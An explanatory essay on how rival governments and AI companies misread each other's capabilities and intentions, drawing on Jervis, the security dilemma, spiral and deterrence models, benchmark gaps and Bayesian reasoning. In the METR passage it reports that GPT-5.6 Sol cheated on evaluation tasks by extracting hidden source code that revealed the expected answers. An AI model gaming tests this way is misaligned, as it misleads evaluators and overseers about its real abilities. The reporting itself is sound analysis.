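# Misreading and feedback in AI competition: how rivals interpret and answer each other's actions

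## How competitors come to misread each other

Governments, armed forces and companies that compete in artificial intelligence (AI) rarely know for certain what their rivals are doing. They see fragments, such as a building, a purchase of computer chips or a speech, and infer the rest. A misperception is a wrong belief about what a rival can do, what it intends, or whether it carried out a particular act. A government that wrongly believes its rival is building a weapon will respond much as it would if the belief were true, and the rival must then interpret that response. Political scientists have studied this process since the early Cold War, mainly for armies and nuclear weapons, and most of the concepts analysts now apply to AI come from that work.

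### The loop in four steps

When one competitor acts, a rival observes part of the action, interprets it, and responds. The first competitor then observes and interprets that response. This is a feedback loop, in which each side's output becomes the other side's input.

Suppose a cloud-computing company in country A builds a very large data centre that can train and run AI models. The company picks a valley with a hydroelectric dam because electricity is cheap there, and it puts up a high fence because the chips inside are expensive. An air base happens to lie thirty kilometres away. Analysts in country B have satellite pictures that show the size of the halls, the power lines, the fence and the air base, but not the electricity price or the list of customers. They conclude that A's armed forces are running a secret AI programme behind a commercial front, and B's government responds by funding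 a military computing centre of its own.

Officials in A know that their data centre is commercial, so it does not occur to them that B built its own in response. They see B's centre as an unprovoked military build-up. A's defence ministry rents a third of the company's data centre, and B's analysts notice uniformed visitors there and take them as confirmation that the site is military. That belief was false when the analysts formed it, but by the second round it is partly true, and little they can observe will show them that they began with a mistake.

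Real officials have reasoned in much this way. Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a 1903 British memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson wrote that a British line would bring Britain a "considerable defensive advantage", while a Russian line to the same place would bring Russia a "considerable offensive advantage". He favoured building. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

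### Who is acting, and what they want

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides a threat into actors, intentions and capabilities. An observer who can see only the capability has to infer the intention, usually from beliefs about the kind of actor involved.

Officials within one government may have different aims. The Federation of American Scientists describes economic policymakers who may focus on productivity and competitiveness, and national security officials who may focus on strategic stability and military advantage. Armed forces want to deter or win wars, so they must plan for what a rival could do as well as what it says it will do. Companies that develop AI models want more capable systems and more customers. Non-state groups, such as insurgents or criminal gangs, may want money, publicity or a political effect, and they often have no territory that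 a rival could threaten in return. Automated systems pursue objectives that people set or that training produced, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether a system's actions reflect its owner's policy. The Federation also considers a more distant possibility, that failures of oversight could make powerful AI systems threats in their own right.

Observers therefore see a data centre as a product if a company builds it and as a weapons programme if an army does, though they sometimes have good reason to doubt the distinction. *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that Chinese leaders want AI for both economic growth and military modernisation. They regard "military-civil fusion", the policy of joining civilian and military development, as an advantage over the United States. An American analyst who sees a large commercial data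 centre in China can reasonably ask whether the armed forces will use it, even if the company's plans are purely commercial.

### The security dilemma

A security dilemma exists when what one side does to be safer makes the other less safe. The classic statement of the idea is John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that groups living alongside each other with no authority above them worry about attack, so they acquire power to protect themselves. This makes their neighbours less secure, and the neighbours prepare for the worst. In his account, this "vicious circle" can arise even if nobody wants conquest.

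Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can bar the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. States seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

Jervis uses the Stag Hunt, a game taken from Rousseau, to explain why even well-meaning states may fail to cooperate. The best outcome for every hunter is that all stay at their posts and catch a stag. The second best is to chase a rabbit while the others stay, the third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and the worst is to stay while somebody else runs off. Suppose, for illustration, that these outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to each of two hunters, and that *p* is the probability a hunter gives to the other staying. Staying is then worth 4*p*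 + 1(1 − *p*), chasing a rabbit is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), and staying is better only if *p* is above one half. If being left alone at the post means starvation, worth −5 instead of 1, the hunter needs to be more than 87.5 percent sure of the other, even though both still prefer the stag. This is why Jervis regards the fear of being exploited as the strongest driver of the dilemma, and why vulnerable states react to weaker evidence than safe ones do.

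He identifies two conditions that ease it. One is that defence has a military advantage over attack. The other is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell offensive or military uses of a technology from defensive or civilian ones. Distinguishability is low for the data centre in the valley, since the same computers could train a translation system or a targeting system.

Leaders make matters worse when they do not understand the dilemma. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. A government does not see that its own arms may frighten others, so it takes their reaction as proof of aggressive plans. In 1949 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation claiming the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection to NATO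 was evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis adds in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders know how hard it is to read other people's intentions, yet generally believe their own are clear. The officials in country A who saw B's computing centre as unprovoked made this mistake.

### Two models with opposite advice

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two rival accounts of how conflicts begin. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, condenses them and makes their disagreement easy to see.

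In the spiral model, one side punishes or threatens the other, expecting it to behave better. The other side, frightened or angry, becomes more aggressive. The first side decides that it was too mild and punishes harder, and two countries with only minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, one side starts by mistakenly making a concession. The other side concludes that pressure works and demands more. When the conceding side finally makes a threat, its opponent does not believe it, goes too far, and sets off a war. The remedy is therefore conciliation in the spiral model and firmness in the deterrence model, and under each model the other's remedy would make things worse.

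The right policy for country B's government depends on the data centre's purpose, which it has misjudged. Suppose B is choosing between offering talks and banning chip sales to A. If the data centre is commercial, the ban will look like an attack on A's economy and may well create the hostility that B fears. If the data centre hides an ambitious weapons programme, talks may only give A more time to pursue it.

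According to the handout, threats are safest when the other side is an aggressor and knows it, because such a state will read any concession as weakness. Conciliation may be safer with aggressors who forget each act of aggression as soon as they commit it, and so don't know that they are aggressors. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when the thing it demands is cumulative, meaning that conceding it gives the other side the means to take more. Advanced chips seem to fit this last condition well.

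Other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for self-feeding conflicts fueled by misperception, and distinguish these from tragic spirals, which arise from security competition. The distinction matters in practice because better information could stop a spiral that rests on a mistake, but may do little to stop one between two states that correctly see each other as dangerous.

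### Arms races, crises and loop gain

Jervis separates two questions about military technology. The first is how much a state must spend to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. The answer affects arms-race stability, a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to answer the other's build-up with a larger one. The second is whether it is better to strike or to wait with the forces that already exist. This affects crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first. One kind of stability can exist without the other. Britain and Germany competed hard in warships before 1914, but when war came both navies prepared to defend themselves, because submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made attack unattractive. On land, both sides believed that the first to move would gain an insurmountable advantage, which created strong pressure to attack early.

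Some engineering terms make the arms-race question easier to analyze. Feedback is negative when the response counteracts the original change, as when a thermostat cools a room that is too warm. It is positive when the response pushes further in the same direction, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the system howls. Arms build-ups that provoke other build-ups are positive feedback, but they don't always escalate without limit. Whether they do depends on the loop gain, the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks after one full round of responses.

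Suppose A adds 100 units of military computing power and B must add 60 to feel as safe as before. If A responds in the same proportion, it adds 36. Each of A's additions is then 0.36 times its previous one, a ratio called the loop gain. Its next two additions are about 13 and 5, and it eventually stops after adding about 156 units in all. Jervis expects this pattern when defence has the advantage, since each increase is smaller than the one that provoked it.

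Now suppose that each side believes the other has added twice as much as it has. When A adds 100 units, B believes it has added 200 and responds by adding 120. A takes those 120 for 240 and adds 144. The loop gain is now 1.44, and the additions will grow until money or electricity runs out. Only the estimates have changed; neither government has become more aggressive or more fearful. The spiral view draws heavily on this kind of arithmetic, and Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* traces the view partly to the mathematical theories of L. F. Richardson.

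### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when leaders choose to intensify a conflict and know that the rival will see it that way. It is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory, as when A's defence ministry rents space in the data centre as a precaution. It is accidental when nobody in authority intended the act, as would happen if an automated system at B's new centre broke into A's networks during a test that was supposed to stay inside the building.

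Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses these distinctions to argue that in a stable situation neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis, so war should come only if somebody deliberately chooses it. He recalls that in 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack. An essay on accidental war in Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." The essay acknowledges that accidents can trigger decisions, and concludes that governments should constrain the decisions as well as prevent the accidents. This argument assumes that a person judges the alarm before any response, as Petrov did.

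### Wrong about what?

Rivals can misjudge what the other side can do, what it intends, or who carried out an action, and each error calls for a different remedy. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives examples of the first two from the Second World War. Few people expected the German blitzkrieg to defeat France, and in the summer of 1939 Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Horowitz raises the danger that a third party could feed false signals to a government's missile-warning algorithm. If the government then blamed its main rival for an attack, it would be making the third error.

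The analysts in country B were right that the computers in the valley could train military models. But they credited the armed forces with a company's work, and this led them to misread the intention behind it. They also misjudged the company's situation because they didn't know how cheap the electricity was. Jervis suspects that mistakes about a rival's circumstances may be more common than mistakes about its motives. However, when a rival does something unwelcome, decision-makers usually conclude that they misread its motives.

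### When the hostile reading is correct

Suspicion is sometimes warranted. British leaders in the 1930s feared a needless spiral, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judges that their policy was well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it "helped destroy Europe". He argues that understanding Hitler correctly would not have kept the peace, because Britain and France would have fought much earlier, while the balance of forces favoured them.

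States can also go to war with a fairly accurate view of their chances. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 although its army put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its ships. Japan's leaders thought the gamble worthwhile because their military position was deteriorating.

It is often hard to tell afterwards which reading of a rival was right. Shortly after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was correct, but Jervis finds no clear sign that he had better evidence or reasoning than the military officials who disagreed with him. British officials had also argued over German intentions before 1914, and historians still cannot say whether the view that guided policy was accurate. Such judgements are also probabilistic, so a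 single case cannot show whether they were sound. An analyst who calls a rival "probably hostile" and later learns that it was not may still have judged the odds correctly.

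## What a rival can and cannot see of an AI capability

A guess about what a rival intends usually starts from an estimate of what it can do. In AI, outsiders can see only some of the evidence for that estimate. Satellite pictures show a large data centre, and anyone with an account can test a released model, but a company or an army can use a model privately for months without outsiders learning that it exists.

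### Chips, data centres and electricity

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that outsiders can track computing power because advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, and the supply chain for them runs through a handful of firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The data centres that house the chips are also expensive and conspicuous. Companies and governments can already make rough but informed estimates of others' computing power.

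An analyst can also estimate the number of chips running in a data centre from its power use. If the site draws 150 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, uses 1.5 kilowatts, about 100,000 chips are running. But the analyst can't tell from this whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Power use also doesn't reveal better training methods. If the engineers find a way to train with half the computation, the site can do twice as much useful training with the same power.

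The owner of a data centre may not be its user. Brundage points out that one country's firms can operate data centres in another, and cites a press report of Chinese companies that flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to get round US chip controls. A count of the chips inside China would understate what those companies can train.

### Released models and their scores

Rivals can learn more about a model once it is released, because outsiders can test it. But the results can vary greatly with decisions that few readers hear about.

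METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's skill by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR estimates a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if it counts cheating as failure, as it normally does. The estimate rises to 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

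The statistical uncertainty is also very large. METR's 95 percent interval runs from 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and from 13 to 11,400 hours for the second. This is partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, as the technology news site The Decoder notes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

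The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, an illustrative rate, that gap equals about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress. Two analysts who each picked one of these figures would disagree by that much about how advanced OpenAI was. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which a foreign government would probably lack.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much a model's score can depend on the testing software. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task and manages its memory. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 percent, at a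 lower cost, in the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in that second harness.

Both results are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, but a government worried about what an opponent could do with Astra should probably pay more attention to the second result, since an opponent would use the best set-up it could find. Neither result shows how well Astra would perform outside games with fixed rules and definite endings.

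It is easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent jump between the models came from the change of harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved the older model's score.

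Developers may also revise their published scores. TNW reports that OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, from 4.2 percent to 2 percent on launch day and later changed it back to 4.2. An analyst who saved the page between the two changes would have recorded less than half the final rate.

The absence of a release can also mislead observers. For about two months after late July 2026, Chinese companies launched only lighter models, while US companies released several flagships. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) writes in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that some observers concluded that Chinese developers had stalled. Others thought these developers had depended on distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and that US countermeasures had now stopped them. The Chinese company Moonshot then unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked above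 GPT-6 Astra on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. The idea of a stall was wrong. Whether the developers had depended on distillation is harder to settle, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model that Moonshot released in July, and Moonshot has an interest in denying the claim.

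### How far behind are Chinese models?

Analysts usually express a lead in months. If China is eight months behind, its best model performs about as well as the best US model did eight months earlier. The research institute Epoch AI calculates such gaps from an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, used its own set of benchmarks to assess a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (NIST, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations quotes DeepSeek's own estimate from its technical paper. Other analysts compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* does this with 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

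| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models, on CAISI's benchmarks | About 8 months |
| NIST | The same, on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| CFR | DeepSeek's own statement about V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
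| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. On one set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A developer can make the gap look small by reporting mostly tests like the mathematics one. Models may also score higher on public benchmarks because their training data included the questions, which would help explain why private benchmarks show larger gaps.

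CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, so its estimate also deserves scrutiny. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Its estimate of eight months is therefore more credible than the estimate of two.

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI gives each AI model a capability level and each task a difficulty. A model has an even chance of success on a task whose difficulty equals its level, and every additional 200 points of capability triples its odds. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12. CAISI's method therefore predicts that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

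A single number can still hide large differences between fields, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed in July 2026. Analysts said it could narrow the gap with the US within "weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, by scaling01's count (2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But British and American government testers then published an assessment of its cyber capabilities (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall for cyberattack ability, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). An official who cares mainly about cyberattacks and an investor who cares about office software could reasonably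 draw opposite conclusions about the same model.

The apparent size of a capability gap also depends on whether it is measured in index points or in days. 佘 reports that in October, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro to narrow the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. By December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind on the same firm's index, although it had matched an earlier US model within 93 days. The difference between the October and December figures remains unexplained, though newer closed models or a revised index could account for it.

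### Spending, and the misreading of DeepSeek's R1

Budgets, job advertisements and staff moves between companies show where a developer puts its effort. They reveal less about the cost of any one capability, because the same people and chips serve many projects. Confusion about costs was central to the reaction when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

R1 worked through problems step by step before answering and performed nearly as well as the best US models of the time. Commentators said it had cost about $5.6 million to train, a tiny fraction of what US companies were spending on AI. Many investors concluded that advanced AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

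The cost came from DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report stated that this covered only V3's official training, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1. A US company's annual investment covers far more than one training run, so the two sums were not comparable.

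In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* that put the cost of R1's additional training at about $294,000. That figure may be accurate for what it covers, but it does not include the cost of building the organisation that produced the model, which outsiders can still only estimate.

Observers judged R1's capability more accurately than its cost. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1. But if CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is right, those who expected lasting parity were wrong.

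### Unreleased models and private use

The gaps in the table compare only models that developers have released or announced. Brundage recalls that companies used to hold finished models back for months, and a lead measured from releases will be wrong whenever one side does this more than the other. CFR says US companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models, so the gap between unreleased models may be widening before outsiders can measure it.

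Outsiders learn about such models largely from the developers. For example, OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Espionage may give a rival a better view of an AI capability. Brundage cites researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, who found that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. The victim may misjudge how much its rival has learned.

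Military use is usually the hardest to observe, although governments and companies sometimes disclose it. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that its Claude model was running in a Top Secret environment to help a US nuclear agency evaluate risks. An observer in Beijing learns from this that the US government uses a commercial model for sensitive work, but not what else the government uses the model for.

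### Distinguishability and the "dead zone"

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, argues that rivals' inability to separate civilian from military use helps to drive the competition. Many accounts treat distinguishability as a property of the technology, but Kot adds two properties of the country that holds it, namely how far private companies must serve the state's aims and how closely the civilian and military industries depend on each other. A data centre will worry rivals more if the government can easily direct the company that owns it.

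Kot uses this to explain American export controls. From the 1990s the United States generally allowed China to buy dual-use goods for civilian purposes and refused sales that would significantly help its armed forces. As Chinese companies, the state and the military became harder to separate, US officials found that policy increasingly difficult to apply. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to the whole country. They presented the restrictions as a limit on China's military power, but some analysts saw an attempt to hold back its economy.

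The sequence of events fits Kot's theory, but American officials who feared China for unrelated reasons might have imposed the same controls. Kot acknowledges that a single case is weak support for a general theory. A study of how Washington sees China can explain only part of a race that also involves Chinese decisions and private ambition. The argument should apply in the other direction too, since Chinese officials may find American companies that work for the government just as hard to classify.

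Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two political scientists who also contributed to the *Artificial General Intelligence Race* collection, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspectors would have to see too much. Inspectors need a minimum level of access to detect cheating, and a state can grant only so much access before the damage to its other secrets outweighs the benefit of an agreement. Inspection can work only if the minimum is no greater than that limit.

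For ships, *d* is low because military vessels generally look different from civilian ones. For nuclear technology, *d* is higher because a reactor can serve peaceful or military ends, but *e* is also high because an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's conventional forces. For AI, *d* is high and *e* is low. To find out whether the data centre in the valley is training a targeting system, country B's inspectors might need to examine algorithms and training data, which could also expose the company's trade secrets and weaknesses in country A's weapons.

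The strength of this argument depends on whether verification requires so much disclosure. Brundage accepts that external signals alone probably won't distinguish civilian from military computing, but he thinks special hardware and software could confirm particular facts without revealing the rest. If they can, *d* falls and the dead zone shrinks.

### Does faster progress make rivals easier to read?

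Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, and Brundage disagree about where the main danger lies in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Kreps argues that the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states do not know what their rivals can do. She points to the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962, when both were deeply uncertain about each other. Faster progress would shorten this period, as long as governments and companies could observe the progress. She also expects AGI to help leaders foresee how others will react to their decisions.

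Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He argues that competing developers cut corners on safety, and that a military balance that changes within weeks gives governments no time to build the habits and channels that eventually made the Cold War more stable. He notes that companies once held models for months before release, but now often report days or weeks of external testing.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. She assumes AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while he predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the long period that worries her will hardly exist.

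The measurements from 2026 support Kreps on openness. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro for download, so CAISI could run the model itself on cloud-based chips, and CAISI corrected an estimate of two months to eight months. ARC Prize published both of Astra's results on launch day, so readers could at least find out why the two results differed.

The case for speed is weaker. Kreps assumes a moderate level of transparency, but rapid progress does not create it, and may make the available information worse. METR has too few long tasks to measure GPT-5.6 Sol reliably, and OpenAI was still changing its published scores on the day it launched Astra. These examples fit Brundage's view that competitors in a hurry take less care, but they do not show that unreliable scores lead to military crises. The R1 episode shook the stock market, but investors recovered and no armed conflict followed.

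There may also be no clear moment when the uncertainty ends. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of AGI might be neither distinct nor observable. When Astra scored 99.9 percent on the test that ARC Prize had designed, OpenAI declared that the age of AGI had begun, but ARC Prize declined to call the model AGI.

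## How an observed action is given a meaning

Two analysts can agree on the number of chips in a data centre and still disagree about what its owner wants. To infer the owner's intentions from the data centre, they have to assume how different kinds of rival would behave. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes those assumptions explicit and shows how much the conclusion depends on them.

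### What a new computing cluster should prove

Suppose an analyst in country B thinks country A is equally likely to be aggressive or merely commercial. Satellite pictures then show that A has built a large computing cluster. The analyst judges that an aggressive country would build one with probability 0.9 and a commercial country with probability 0.8.

Out of 100 aggressive countries and 100 commercial ones, 90 of the aggressive countries and 80 of the commercial ones would build the cluster. Aggressive countries would then make up 90 of the 170 builders, or 53 percent, compared with 50 percent of all the countries. Seeing the cluster should make the analyst only slightly more suspicious, because commercial countries build clusters almost as readily as aggressive ones.

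A colleague wrongly puts the probability that a commercial country would build such a cluster at 0.3. On that assumption, 90 of the 120 countries that build one, or 75 percent, are aggressive. The colleague's arithmetic is correct and the pictures are genuine, but the estimate of how a harmless country behaves is wrong. An analyst who has spent a career studying hostile countries may never have checked that estimate.

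Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly when it uses odds:

odds after = odds before × P(cluster if aggressive) ÷ P(cluster if commercial)

Dividing the two probabilities gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125 for the analyst and 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 for the colleague. Both start with even odds that A is aggressive and see the same three clusters, each an independent sighting. The analyst multiplies the odds by 1.125 three times and reaches a 59 percent probability that A is aggressive. The colleague multiplies them by 3 three times and reaches 96 percent.

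This calculation works only if the sightings are independent. If A's government cut electricity prices and three companies responded by building clusters, the second and third sightings add little to the first, and an analyst who multiplies anyway counts the same evidence three times.

Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* describes how the German invasion of Norway in 1940 surprised both Norway and Britain, even though they had detected German ships heading towards Norway. They had expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and the ships' early course seemed to confirm this. But the course was just as consistent with an invasion, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 and the sighting should have left them about as unsure as before. Similarly, while Hitler demanded only areas with ethnic German populations, observers could believe either that he wanted to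 unite all Germans or that his ambitions had no limit. The takeover of Czechoslovakia did not fit the first belief, and it convinced the appeasers that they had to stop him.

### The regular errors

Jervis's article draws on diplomatic history and psychology to set out fourteen hypotheses about how decision-makers misread each other. Several of them explain how an analyst might arrive at a figure like 0.3.

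People tend to fit new information to what they already believe. In an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, people were slower to recognise playing cards with the colours of the suits reversed, and sometimes took them for normal cards at first. After 1871, Bismarck mainly wanted to preserve the existing order in Europe, but for at least ten years most European statesmen thought he was planning aggression. His manoeuvres to keep the peace looked much like his earlier ones to prepare for war.

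Jervis doesn't think it is always irrational to fit evidence to existing beliefs, since nobody can interpret evidence without some prior theory. Churchill and Vansittart were right about Germany, but Churchill fitted each Nazi action to his beliefs just as Chamberlain did. Under Bayes' rule, earlier beliefs also carry weight, but they can't be confirmed by every possible observation. If seeing uniformed visitors at A's data centre would make an analyst more suspicious, not seeing them should make the analyst at least slightly less suspicious. If the analyst instead treats their absence as proof of concealment, neither their presence nor their absence can count in A's favour.

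Decision-makers also see a rival as more centralised and deliberate than it is. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle their dispute. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's were carrying out official policy. In AI, this error can lead an analyst to treat a company's data centre, a general's speech and a university's research grant as parts of one plan, even though the three organisations acted for separate reasons.

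The debate in Washington may look more uniform from Beijing than it is. *Under Pressure* (Cerny and Truex, 2024) draws on more than 50 interviews and a survey of nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals. It found noticeably diverse views on China, but many participants perceived "groupthink" or "hawkflation". If professionals inside the debate have this impression, an analyst in Beijing who knows it mainly from published articles probably will too.

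Early in the Second World War, Germany and, to a lesser extent, Britain wanted to limit the targets they bombed. Like the officials in country A, each assumed that its own aims were obvious, and this undermined restraint. Each knew its own limits and its reasons for apparent exceptions, such as the German attack on Rotterdam, and wrongly thought that the other side understood them too. Neither could bomb as accurately as it believed, so the damage on the ground did not clearly show restraint.

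Officials tend to credit their own influence when a rival does something welcome, but look for causes inside the rival when it does something unwelcome. For example, an American official might credit US pressure for a new Chinese safety rule, but explain China's investment in its own chips as a long-standing ambition and overlook the effect of export controls. In *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Jackson suggests that Americans ask of each unwelcome Chinese move, "To what extent are they responding to what we are doing?"

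Jervis thinks leaders overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. But he adds that correcting the estimate might not change their policy, because the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Suppose B would lose 1 unit by arming against a peaceful A and 10 units by trusting an aggressive A. Arming is the better choice whenever the probability that A is aggressive is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, so B would arm whether its analysts put that probability at 53 percent or 75 percent. If arming against a peaceful A would start an arms race, and B would lose 10 units instead of 1, the threshold rises to 50 percent. A government that ignores how its rival will respond may underestimate the loss from arming.

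### Offers from a rival

Reactive devaluation means discounting an offer because of who makes it. A negotiator who would accept an inspection plan from an ally finds the same plan suspicious when a rival proposes it.

Some of this discount is justified. Jervis criticises the psychologist Charles Osgood for treating Western distrust of anything the Soviets praised as a failure of logic. Someone who believes the Soviets are aggressive has reason to look for a hidden advantage in a proposal they approve. Distrust becomes a bias when it exceeds what the rival's interests and knowledge justify, or when it persists after a careful check of the terms finds no such advantage.

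Group discussion does not seem to remove reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because a rival made it. In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues ran three large experiments on this and other biases that favour hawkish choices. Groups were as susceptible as individuals, whether they had a hierarchy or decided as equals, and diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed those estimates less when new information arrived. A committee that begins with a hostile view of a rival may therefore be slow to recognise a sincere offer.

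### Experiments in the United States and China

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, is the most direct test of how Americans and Chinese read each other. It uses linked survey experiments in the two countries. According to Abbe's *Perceiving a Competitor* (2026), a US Army War College monograph, the researchers collected their data in 2016 and used two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii.

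Chinese and American respondents both attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other country's to offensive ones. The effect was stronger in China, where respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

The researchers also tested a common remedy by asking respondents to consider the other side's perceptions first. This made Americans more willing to answer de-escalation with de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate. The Chinese respondents already tended to see American actions as signals of resolve, and they saw de-escalation as weakness. In effect, the exercise moved the Americans towards the response that the spiral model recommends and the Chinese towards the one that the deterrence model recommends.

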